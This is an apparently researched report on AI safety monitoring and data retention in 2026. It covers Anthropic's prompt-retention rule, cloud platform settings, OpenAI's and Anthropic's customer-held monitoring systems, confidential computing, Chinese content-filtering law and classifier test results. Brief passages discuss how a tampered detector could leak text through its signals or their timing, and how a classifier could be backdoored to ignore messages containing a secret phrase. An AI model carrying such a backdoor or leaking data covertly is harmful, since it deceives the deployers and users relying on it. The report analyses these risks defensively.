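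The June outage affected American and European customers equally, so it can be used to test these explanations against each other. If European deployers moved more of their safety checks in-house afterwards than similar American ones did, concern about foreign control would be a likely reason. If both groups moved their checks in-house to the same extent, a general worry about reliability would explain it better. Companies that sell hosted classifiers could make a first comparison from their own usage records.

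## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for safety monitoring

Many of the customers who objected to Anthropic's storage of prompts were American, so the dispute also helps to separate worry about confidentiality from worry about foreign control. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the export order took them offline. Under a new condition, it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced systems that look for misuse across many requests but can leave the text in storage the customer controls.

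### The rule of 9 June

The rule covered only Anthropic's most capable models, but it applied on every platform that sold them. Anthropic said that its software can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests, and that it wanted to be cautious with such a capable model. Individual subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule mattered to organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), which often have the most sensitive data.

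These organisations could keep ZDR for older Claude models. To use Fable 5, a company that bought directly from Anthropic had to turn on retention for a workspace (a separate area of its account), but its other workspaces kept ZDR. A company with ZDR on Microsoft's Azure had to create a separate Azure subscription for Fable 5. A bank could therefore let its programmers use Fable 5 while its lawyers stayed on an older model, but it had to make sure nobody pasted client files into the workspace with retention.

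By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, automated systems flag it, and each access leaves a record that the reviewers cannot change. Eligible customers can also hold their own encryption keys and get logs of who looked at their data. These controls protect customers against curious or careless employees, but Anthropic still has the text and could be ordered to hand it over. Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days, and longer during a safety investigation or when the law requires it.

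### How Amazon Bedrock enforced the rule

Amazon's Bedrock service turned the rule into a technical setting. In June 2026, AWS let customers choose between three main modes:

- **None:** AWS stores no prompts or answers and shares none with the model's developer.
- **Default:** The model's own policy applies. AWS may keep text to look for abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
- **Provider data share:** AWS may keep text and share it with the developer, if the model requires this.

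Each model accepted only certain modes, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only "provider data share". If a customer had chosen another mode, Bedrock showed these models as unavailable and blocked requests to them. Customers could set the mode for a whole account or for one project, and the project's setting took priority. The Munich insurer could have kept its account on "none" and allowed sharing only in a project that contained no customer data.

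Customers were unlikely to agree to sharing by accident, because at launch they had to change the setting with a programming command. AWS had not yet added the setting to its web console. Choosing the sharing mode for Fable 5 did not expose other models' traffic. AWS did not share text from Claude Opus 4.8 even in the same project, including when Opus answered a request that Fable's safety classifier had refused.

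### Did Anthropic receive the text?

AWS and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what happened to Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock. AWS stated in its June documentation that it shared prompts and answers with Anthropic. It also contrasted Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which did not require data "to leave AWS's boundary". But Anthropic promised on its page about the rule that retained data "stays in AWS".

According to AWS's later documentation, which also covers newer versions of Fable, AWS stores and reviews the traffic itself and does not share it with Anthropic. This matches Anthropic's account, so the text probably stays with AWS. The arrangement may have changed after June, or AWS may have described the permission it was requesting instead of what it actually did. Customers who turned on the sharing mode in June had agreed to let Anthropic receive their text, so a cautious deployer should assume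 that Anthropic received it.

The companies' statements are easier to reconcile for Google's cloud. Google requires permission to share Fable traffic with Anthropic, while Anthropic promises that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software searches the logs where they are, which Google's terms allow. Anthropic makes no similar promise for Azure, where it is also the data processor for Claude, so a deployer using Azure should assume that Anthropic holds the text.

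These differences matter more for confidentiality than for jurisdiction. A hospital that buys Claude through Bedrock has one fewer company reading its messages. But AWS, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are all American, so the choice of platform mainly determines which company would receive an American warrant.

### What customers objected to

The rule deterred some business customers, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. It did not say how many stayed away, so the amount of business it lost is hard to estimate.

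Anthropic listed the objections it had heard. A company that gives another supplier custody of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. It also has internal rules for storing and auditing such data. Many regulated companies also wanted only their own staff to review flagged conversations.

An objection concerns jurisdiction if it would disappear once the provider moved to the customer's own country. These objections would not, because most of the customers Anthropic named were already in the same country as Anthropic. Anthropic consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, as well as companies such as Comcast and Visa. An American bank that objected wanted fewer outsiders to have its data. Refusing to let an American company store its prompts would not protect it from American courts, since a court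 could order the bank itself to produce them.

European customers had the same concerns and also objected to having their data stored in the United States. Anthropic's own API stores data only there, so under the rule, a service that normally kept nothing now kept a European company's messages in the US. Anthropic didn't mention this objection in its announcement. Customers may have raised it less often, or Anthropic may have preferred to write about problems it could solve.

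### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing and argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI was competing for Anthropic's unhappy customers, but Anthropic described the complaints very similarly.

One version of the system, for customers with ZDR, keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores the text and, according to the preview, the customer controls the encryption keys. In both, OpenAI's software examines related interactions together, and OpenAI's staff don't see the text even when the software flags it.

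Suppose an employee of the Munich insurer asks a chatbot about weaknesses in a company's software one day and about avoiding detection the next. OpenAI's software compares the two conversations, which are held in the insurer's storage, and sends the insurer a full alert. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected misuse, for example that it looks like a serious cyberattack. The insurer investigates using its own records and might find that the employee is a security tester who is allowed to ask such questions.

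If the insurer ignores the alert, OpenAI can still use the signal to decide whether to enforce its rules, which could mean restricting the insurer's access. Because OpenAI cannot read the conversations to check whether the software made a mistake, it may penalize a customer that broke no rules or act too late against one that did. The insurer can appeal and may choose to send OpenAI evidence, but it would struggle to make its case if that evidence were confidential, such as a client's unpublished security report.

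In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic at the time wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. He also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Under OpenAI's approach, the customer has to keep that information and do the investigating.

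### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, together with Fable 5.1. The replacement stores the text used for monitoring in the customer's cloud account, using a service such as Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage. The customer can use its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen login details.

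The system sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a deployer has to check which ones it has turned on. If it has turned on only customer-owned storage, Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to open flagged conversations.

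Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. This bill should be small for a text chatbot, because a million messages of 2 kilobytes each total only 2 gigabytes. Trained staff to read the flags will usually cost much more. The cloud bill can include egress fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their network. This suggests that in some set-ups the text leaves the customer's storage for analysis, though the permanent copy stays there.

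Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for responding to a flag and no penalty for ignoring one. It also leaves open whether Anthropic gets a copy of the flag. If it doesn't, a careless customer could let misuse continue until a real-time classifier blocked it. Worse, if criminals set up a company to buy access to Claude, they would learn from the flag that their misuse had been detected. Anthropic reduces this risk by approving customers individually, but someone who steals an honest company's login details needs no approval. In that case, the flag would go to the honest company, which has the strongest reason to act on it.

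The table compares both systems with the provider-held logs that Anthropic required in June. It assumes the customer has turned on all of Anthropic's options.

| | Provider-held logs | OpenAI, customer's storage | OpenAI, its own storage | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Infrastructure the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's own cloud account |
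| Who holds the keys | The provider, or eligible customers | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| Who runs the analysis | The provider | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged conversations | Type and severity of the problem | Type and severity of the problem | Nothing that Anthropic has announced |
| Who reviews a flag | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI if the law requires it | The customer |
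| If the customer ignores a flag | The provider can investigate and act | OpenAI can act on the signal alone | OpenAI can act on the signal alone | No announced consequence |

### What customer-held keys do

OpenAI already offers customer-held keys for stored data, but they give the customer limited secrecy because OpenAI can still have the data decrypted. According to OpenAI's instructions, the customer creates a key in a cloud company's key management service, and the key never leaves that service. The customer then gives OpenAI a role with permission to ask the service to encrypt and decrypt data. Customers can add their own restrictions, provided that OpenAI can still make both kinds of request.

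OpenAI's software can therefore read the text, as any misuse detector must. The customer can log each request to use the key and can withdraw the permission to use it, which makes everything OpenAI has stored unreadable. A thief who copied OpenAI's disks would get nothing useful, but someone who took over the software that has the permission could read the text until the customer noticed and withdrew the permission.

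Private Safety Processing may limit its software more strictly than the existing service does. But OpenAI's assurance that its staff have no copy of the keys does not by itself rule out decryption, because the existing service shows that a company can decrypt data without having the key.

### Do the new systems satisfy a deployer worried about American law?

Both systems improve the Munich insurer's position. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it can keep its monitoring records in its own cloud account, presumably in a European data centre, instead of on Anthropic's servers in the United States. An American prosecutor who wanted last week's messages would have to approach the insurer or the cloud company, because Anthropic would have no archive of them. If the insurer held the encryption keys, the cloud company might be able to hand over only encrypted text.

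But the insurer's storage would probably still be on an American cloud. The three storage services Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI's key management works with the same three companies and Oracle. The CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, so a prosecutor might argue that the cloud company controls the key service as well as the disks, or that an AI company controls any archive its software can open. European courts could not stop an American judge from accepting either argument.

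An American company still controls both the detector and the model, and every message passes through both in readable form. The company could therefore comply with an order to collect future messages even without an archive. Customer-held storage also would not have helped in June, when the American government's export order made Anthropic switch off the models.

Another problem with OpenAI's version is that the signal it receives may itself be personal data. A warning about a suspected cyberattack, if OpenAI can link it to one employee's account, could harm that employee more than the prompts would. OpenAI's *Your data* excludes metadata without customer content from its data residency commitment. Safety signals seem to fit that exclusion, so OpenAI might store them in the United States even when the customer has chosen Europe. The insurer would then need a legal basis for the transfer.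 The insurer could reduce the problem by not sending OpenAI identifiers for individual users, but this would make it harder for the software to link conversations from the same person.

Anthropic's design avoids most of this if the flags do go only to the customer. It would also fit better with the limits on data exports and secondary use that would apply from level 2 of the European Commission's proposed cloud law. A flag sent to a hospital in Munich for its own use is easier to defend under these rules than one sent to OpenAI in California. At level 3, neither system would help, because a hospital could not buy the American model.

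For customers that previously had ZDR, both systems also create a new archive. The developers of OpenPCC, a standard for confidential cloud computing, argue in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that providers must not store prompts if they want to guarantee that nobody can steal or subpoena them. They have an interest in saying so, but the basic point is correct. The insurer's new archive could attract hackers, and German courts could order the insurer to produce it. Anyone who wants German law to govern the data should accept the risk of a court order.

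### Confidential computing

Both systems require the customer to trust that the provider's software sends out only what the provider has promised. Gogia considers the design feasible, but thinks the hard part is giving customers a way to verify it. Confidential computing partly solves this by using a trusted execution environment, where the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects data only on a disk or while it travels. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the provider should be unable to read the data even with full administrative control of the server.

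A customer could combine this with remote attestation, in which the processor proves which program it is running:

1. The provider lets the customer or an auditor inspect the detector's code. They calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The detector starts inside the protected area, and the processor signs a message containing the fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
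3. The customer's key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. It releases the key only if both are correct.
4. The detector decrypts the text, analyses it and sends out a signal. The readable text never leaves the protected area.

This would be much stronger than a promise. If an employee, a hacker or a government agency made the provider replace the detector with one that copied messages, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key.

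The size of the signal also limits how much a malicious detector could leak. Suppose the detector can report one of eight types of misuse and one of four levels of severity. Each signal then has 8 × 4 = 32 possible values, which is 5 bits, or about enough to encode one letter. Leaking a 100-letter message would take around 100 signals, and the customer would probably notice that many. The detector could leak more through the timing of the signals, so the customer might want the system to send them at fixed intervals.

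Confidential computing can't show that the detector is accurate or fair, because a fingerprint only identifies the program. The customer also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and most manufacturers of suitable processors are American. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. Even if the detector is protected, the same text is readable on the servers that produce the answers unless the model also runs in a trusted execution environment.

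Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, he argues that the technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access to customers' data, and that it gives guarantees auditors can check. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

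When attackers find a way around a detector, the provider wants to replace it within hours. But each new version has a new fingerprint, and the customer should approve it only after someone has inspected the code. Inspecting every update may leave the customer running an outdated detector for weeks, while approving updates automatically gives up most of the protection that inspection provides. A large bank could pay an auditor to be on call, but a small clinic would probably have to accept whatever the provider sent.

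Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions trusted execution environments or attestation. A deployer should ask both companies whether it can verify which program opens its archive, and who approves changes to that program.

### Where things stood in late November 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule still applied by default, and the company had extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta later that month, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the first customers were already using it. Other companies can apply through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

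In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models, normally only for their own internal business applications. The Munich insurer could apply for it to cover a tool that helps employees draft letters, but probably not to cover its public chatbot. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

Temporary ZDR is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument. In June the company insisted on retention because its software could not find the most serious misuse without it. From September it let some customers use the same models with only real-time checks. Anthropic may have judged that employees of approved companies are unlikely to misuse the models. That is reasonable, although stolen login details were among its own reasons for monitoring these companies. Commercial pressure probably also influenced the decision.

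OpenAI's documentation lists Private Safety Processing as an option for customers with zero data retention who set up their own storage and meet additional technical requirements. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that the option doesn't cover consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it previewed the system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of a technical white paper.

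OpenAI has reserved the right to take a step similar to Anthropic's by making particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It would then keep their text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, under an arrangement it used to call "Eyes Off". For its main text interface, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Its staff may not read the logs "unless required by applicable law".

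That exception matters little to an American company worried about reviewers reading its logs, but it is the main issue for a European deployer worried about American legal orders. If only the customer's keys could unlock the logs, OpenAI's staff would be unable to read them even when the law required it. OpenAI may have to ask the customer for access, or it may have another way to decrypt the logs. A deployer should find out which before relying on the keys for protection.

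There is no public evidence that either system detects as much misuse as monitoring provider-held logs does, and neither company's announcement gives a detection or false-alarm rate. Both systems should find more misuse than ordinary ZDR does, because they can connect requests that a real-time filter checks separately. They will probably still miss some misuse that provider-held logs would reveal, because the provider's investigators can no longer read suspicious conversations from different customers side by side, which is how they have linked some criminal groups. Investigators also can't examine false alarms to improve the detector unless customers choose to share them.

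The providers could measure part of this loss without reading any customer's messages. A group of banks could let testers plant simulated attacks in their traffic, some confined to one bank and others spread across several. Anthropic could run its detector on each bank's archive separately and on a combined copy of the simulated traffic, at the same false-alarm rate. If the detector found the attacks confined to single banks but missed those spread across several, the banks and Anthropic would know which signals they still had to share.

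## China: domestic safety tools by law and by exclusion

Deployers in mainland China usually can't use American hosted safety tools, though European deployers who accept some legal risk usually still can. Chinese law restricts sending users' messages abroad and requires public chatbots to filter content the government prohibits, while OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve the country. Deployers there have to use Chinese hosted services or run a classifier themselves.

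### Sending prompts out of China

Three laws restrict data exports. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the fines and added a general article on AI. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts exports of "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, covers data about people, so it affects most chatbots.

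Under the third law, a company that sends personal information abroad must tell people who will receive it, usually get their separate consent, and assess the risks. It may also have to use an official transfer procedure. Since March 2024, the procedure has depended on how many people's data the company has exported since 1 January of the same year:

| People whose data the company exports | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information, such as health data |
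|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Government security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Government security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Government security assessment | Government security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure generally need the government's assessment to export personal data, no matter how many people it covers, and so does anyone who exports important data. Some transfers are exempt, such as those needed to book a foreign hotel for a customer.

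A hospital in Shanghai that wanted to send patients' chatbot messages to a moderation service in the United States would need a standard contract or a certificate even for one patient, because the messages contain health data. If 50 new patients a day used the chatbot from the start of January, the hospital would reach 10,000 patients by late July and need a government assessment. It could hardly argue that the transfer was necessary, since it could buy a similar service in China.

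A small online shop would need no official procedure if 80,000 customers a year asked its chatbot about deliveries and none revealed anything sensitive. Chinese data law therefore doesn't exclude every foreign safety tool. Like the GDPR, it restricts deployers with sensitive data the most.

Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval from the Chinese authorities. An American-owned moderation service with servers in Shanghai could face the same kind of conflict over a US warrant as one with servers in Frankfurt.

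### What a public chatbot has to filter

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, so they exempt a company's internal assistant. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Any company that offers generative AI to the public needs a place on the regulator's list (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files' metadata.

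The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, specifies the safety duties. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft as a supporting document that made the Interim Measures more specific. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, points out that such standards become mandatory in practice when regulators rely on them.

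The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. For each type, it suggests a minimum number of banned keywords and of test questions:

| Group of risks | Types | Keywords per type | Questions to test answers, per type | Questions the model must refuse, per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
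| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as harm to health or privacy | 7 | None | 20 | None |
| Wrong or useless answers in services such as medical information | 2 | None | 20 | None |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries in total, and the company must update it at least once a week. To test the model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also tests at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. With 300 of each, the model may answer no more than 15 of the first group and refuse no more than 15 of the second.

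The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model has to answer acceptable questions on these subjects while avoiding the listed risks, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything political.

Weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm have no separate categories. Questions about bombs could come under terrorism or violence, and questions about hacking under "other content prohibited by laws". The closest match for self-harm is harm to someone's physical or mental health, a category that needs only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, or 1%. If the test sample had the same proportions, a chatbot could give dangerous answers to all of those questions, lose only one percentage point and still pass, because the pass mark is 90%.

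The standard does require extra protection for services such as medical information and psychological counselling, but sets no pass rate for it. Other Chinese documents cover severe harms more fully. A government-backed AI safety framework from September 2025 discusses the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed that a human take over when a user of a companion chatbot says they intend to kill themselves.

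In one respect, the standard requires more monitoring than Europe's AI Act. Companies must check both what users type and what the model answers, using keywords, classifiers or other methods. They must also set a limit on prohibited messages and suspend service to users who repeatedly exceed it. This requires at least a running count for each user, which is a simple form of cross-session detection. The rule could stop someone who tries hundreds of versions of a request for a weapon, but it also applies to someone who keeps asking about a banned political subject.

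Companies may not follow all of this closely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### American companies' refusal to serve China

OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China or Hong Kong. In June 2024 it warned developers there that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. The ban also covers its free moderation service, so the Shanghai shop could not use that service even though Chinese data law might allow it.

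Anthropic goes further by also restricting access by ownership. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. The Munich insurer would lose Claude if a Chinese group bought a majority of its shares. One of Anthropic's reasons was that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. European critics of the CLOUD Act make a similar argument about American companies.

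ChinaTechNews's *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) attributes the absence of ChatGPT and Claude from China to the country's registration requirement, but OpenAI and Anthropic also don't want to sell there. Even if China dropped the requirement, deployers there would still have no access to OpenAI's moderation service or Anthropic's classifiers.

The bans don't prevent all use. In November 2026, *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (TechNode) carried a headline about ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly tightening its employees' access to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even when they paid for it themselves. But a hospital can't rely for its safety checks on accounts that the provider may close at any time.

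Microsoft is a partial exception. When OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models on Azure from data centres outside mainland China. These customers would get Azure's filters, but their prompts would leave the country and China's data transfer rules would apply.

A Chinese company, 21Vianet, also operates a version of Azure inside China, separate from Microsoft's global cloud and with its own accounts, contracts and list of services. Microsoft's descriptions of its content filters and abuse monitoring apply to the global cloud, so a 21Vianet customer may not get either. The customer needs written confirmation of which filters 21Vianet offers, who reviews flagged messages and where the records go.

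### Chinese tools and what tests show

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all sell hosted moderation services from data centres in China, so the Shanghai hospital could use one without exporting any data. These companies also have enough customers to compare traffic across a very large market. A localisation law is therefore less of a handicap for a Chinese deployer than for one in a small country, where a local service might have traffic from only a few organisations. But a Chinese service would still miss the part of a campaign that takes place on American platforms.

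Little public evidence shows how accurate the hosted Chinese services are. Open-weight classifiers are easier to assess because anyone can run them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was among the best in the English tests by Waibl and colleagues, including on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

Qwen3Guard differs most from Western classifiers on Chinese politics. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Alibaba built a test set of 1,412 Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics and labelled 862 of them harmful. The table compares F1 scores on that set with scores on three public sets. HarmBench includes requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, SimpleSafetyTests includes prompts about suicide and self-harm, and WildGuardTest, which Alibaba also translated into Chinese, covers a mixture of harms.

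| Classifier | Chinese politics | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | WildGuardTest, English | WildGuardTest, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 88.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 48.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard | 17.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 13.0 | 60.6 | 83.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 |

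Language explains little of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on politics. Llama Guard 3 lost only 6 points when Alibaba translated WildGuardTest into Chinese, but it scored 19.8 on the political prompts, nearly 69 points below Qwen3Guard. That score implies that it flagged only about 11 or 12% of the prompts Alibaba considered harmful, unless its flags were less accurate than random guesses.

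A program that flagged every prompt would get a political score of 76, though, because 61% of the prompts count as harmful. Qwen3Guard beats that in strict mode but scores only 72.3 in loose mode. Alibaba also decided which prompts were harmful. Its policy defines the category as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures that could deceive the public. Under an authoritarian government, officials may call a true statement a falsehood. Meta and Google didn't design their classifiers to enforce Chinese political rules, so a low political score isn't a safety failure for a deployer in Europe.

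If a Shanghai hospital used Llama Guard 3 alone to screen a public chatbot, the tool would miss most of the content the regulator wants caught. The hospital could add a Chinese keyword list or a second classifier, or use a model that follows a written policy.

Qwen3Guard's categories are broader than the national standard's in some ways. It has a separate category for suicide and self-harm, and it places weapons under violence and hacking under non-violent crime. Alibaba evidently trained it for more than compliance with the standard. About 27% of the training examples are in Chinese, 22% are in English, and only 3% are in German. A clinic in Munich should therefore test it on German messages.

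Like gpt-oss-safeguard, some newer Chinese classifiers follow a policy that the deployer writes. *SingGuard 8b* describes an open-weight one from Ant Group's inclusionAI team that checks images as well as text. The Munich clinic could write a policy without the Chinese political rules that the Shanghai hospital could include.

### Apple's AI features in China

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for iPhones, in 2024, but had not publicly released them in China by early December 2026. *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (MacRumors, February 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that they might arrive as early as May 2025. Alibaba was reportedly building a system for the phone to censor and filter the output of Apple's own models.

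The regulator registered Apple's service only in July 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) cited a source who expected Apple to use models from both Alibaba and Baidu. In August, AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter who said Apple had also trained a model for China. ChinaTechNews's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reported that Apple still needed permits from the industry ministry before it could add Alibaba's models to its phones.

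Developers have been able to test the features since 4 November. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still put the public launch in December. The first version includes writing tools, translation and summaries of emails, but not Apple's new Siri or its image generator, Image Playground.

*iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (TechNode, 2026) describes code indicating that iPhones in China process Apple Intelligence requests on the device and send them to neither Apple nor the local company that supplies the "security mechanism". The phone downloads this mechanism and updates it automatically. The code does not name the company.

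If a request needs broader knowledge, Siri can pass it to Alibaba's Qwen model. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that the phone first asks the user for permission, and that Alibaba promises not to train its models on these requests. MacDailyNews reports that cloud requests go to servers in China and not to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple uses elsewhere to keep such requests private.

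The filter on the phone closely matches the national standard's rules for models that run on a device. Those rules require a security module that checks the model's output with tools such as keyword lists, and regular updates to the lists whenever the device is online. The module must also keep safety logs that the device can upload or export locally. Apple's design may meet the log requirement through local export. According to the test code, Apple will also collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate, so outsiders can't yet tell exactly what leaves the phone.

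Apple's on-device filter is better for privacy than a hosted one because the user's text can stay on the phone. But neither the user nor, apparently, Apple fully controls what it blocks. A European hospital that runs its own classifier controls both its data and its rules, whereas Apple's filter keeps the data local but applies rules set by the Chinese state. According to MacDailyNews, iPhones sold in mainland China keep the Chinese version, and its restrictions, when their owners travel abroad.

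### The American rule on bulk data

In the opposite direction, a US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the sensitive data that Americans may make available to China and five other countries, or to people and companies linked to them. It bans some transactions, such as selling the data, and allows others, including supplier contracts, only if they meet strict security requirements.

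The American rule applies when a company makes available, within 12 months, health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, biometric identifiers for more than 1,000, or the genomes of more than 100. China requires a government assessment at the same threshold for health data. Below that threshold, the American rule generally does not apply, but China still requires a contract or certificate, even for one patient's record.

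If a hospital in Boston sent 20,000 patients' messages to a moderation service in China, the hospital would have to follow the security requirements, which are meant to stop the Chinese supplier from seeing data that is readable or can be linked to a person. The hospital probably couldn't comply, because a classifier has to read the text to check it. Removing names wouldn't exempt the messages, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

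Moving the service to Singapore probably wouldn't help if a Chinese company owned it, since the rule also covers companies at least 50% Chinese-owned. A small American shop that checks harmless questions about deliveries could still use the Chinese service. Few American deployers are likely to notice the restriction, because they have good domestic tools and little reason to send messages to China for checking.

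### Why open weights escape most of these rules

The Boston hospital can download Qwen3Guard and run it on its own machines without giving Alibaba any data. The Justice Department's rule controls access to Americans' data, not the use of software written by a Chinese company. The rule would be a problem only if the hospital let Alibaba's engineers read the messages, for example to fix a fault.

OpenAI's list of supported countries covers its services but not the open weights of gpt-oss-safeguard. If the Shanghai hospital runs that model locally, no prompts leave China and OpenAI has no traffic to block. The hospital could write the regulator's political rules into the model's policy, although it would have to test how well an American model follows them in Chinese. The national standard's section on checking users' messages does not require a Chinese-made classifier.

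A deployer doesn't need its own hardware to run Qwen3Guard. Gcore, a cloud company based in Luxembourg, sells private copies of the model at a fixed monthly price, according to its *Deploy Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B for advanced AI safety moderation*. European law applies to Gcore as it does to any supplier, but Alibaba has no part in the processing.

A public chatbot in China must filter what the government prohibits whichever classifier it uses, including one with open weights. Deployers also still need to trust the classifier's developer. Someone could train a classifier to ignore harmful messages that contain a secret phrase, and ordinary tests would probably not reveal it. China's own standard tells companies to inspect their models regularly for such backdoors.

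### A safety industry tied to censorship

China now has hosted moderation services from several large companies and some of the world's best open classifiers. The law probably helped by creating steady demand, since every public chatbot needs filters, test questions and people to monitor it. Some of the companies that build these tools also helped draft the national standard, whose drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Ant Group and DeepSeek.

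But Meta, Google and OpenAI released open classifiers even though their home market has no law like China's and no keyword quotas. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to build good filters, and the American bans removed competition from some of the strongest foreign services. The test results suggest that the law played a limited role. Qwen3Guard does far better than Western classifiers on Chinese politics, which the rules emphasise, but scores about the same as the best of them on direct requests for weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, where the rules require much less.

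Safety tools in China also enforce censorship, because a company has to use the same filters, logs and suspensions against a critic of the government as against a would-be bomb-maker. Better cross-session detection would make both easier to find. A Chinese deployer that wanted to protect only against violence and fraud could not legally leave political censorship out of a public chatbot.

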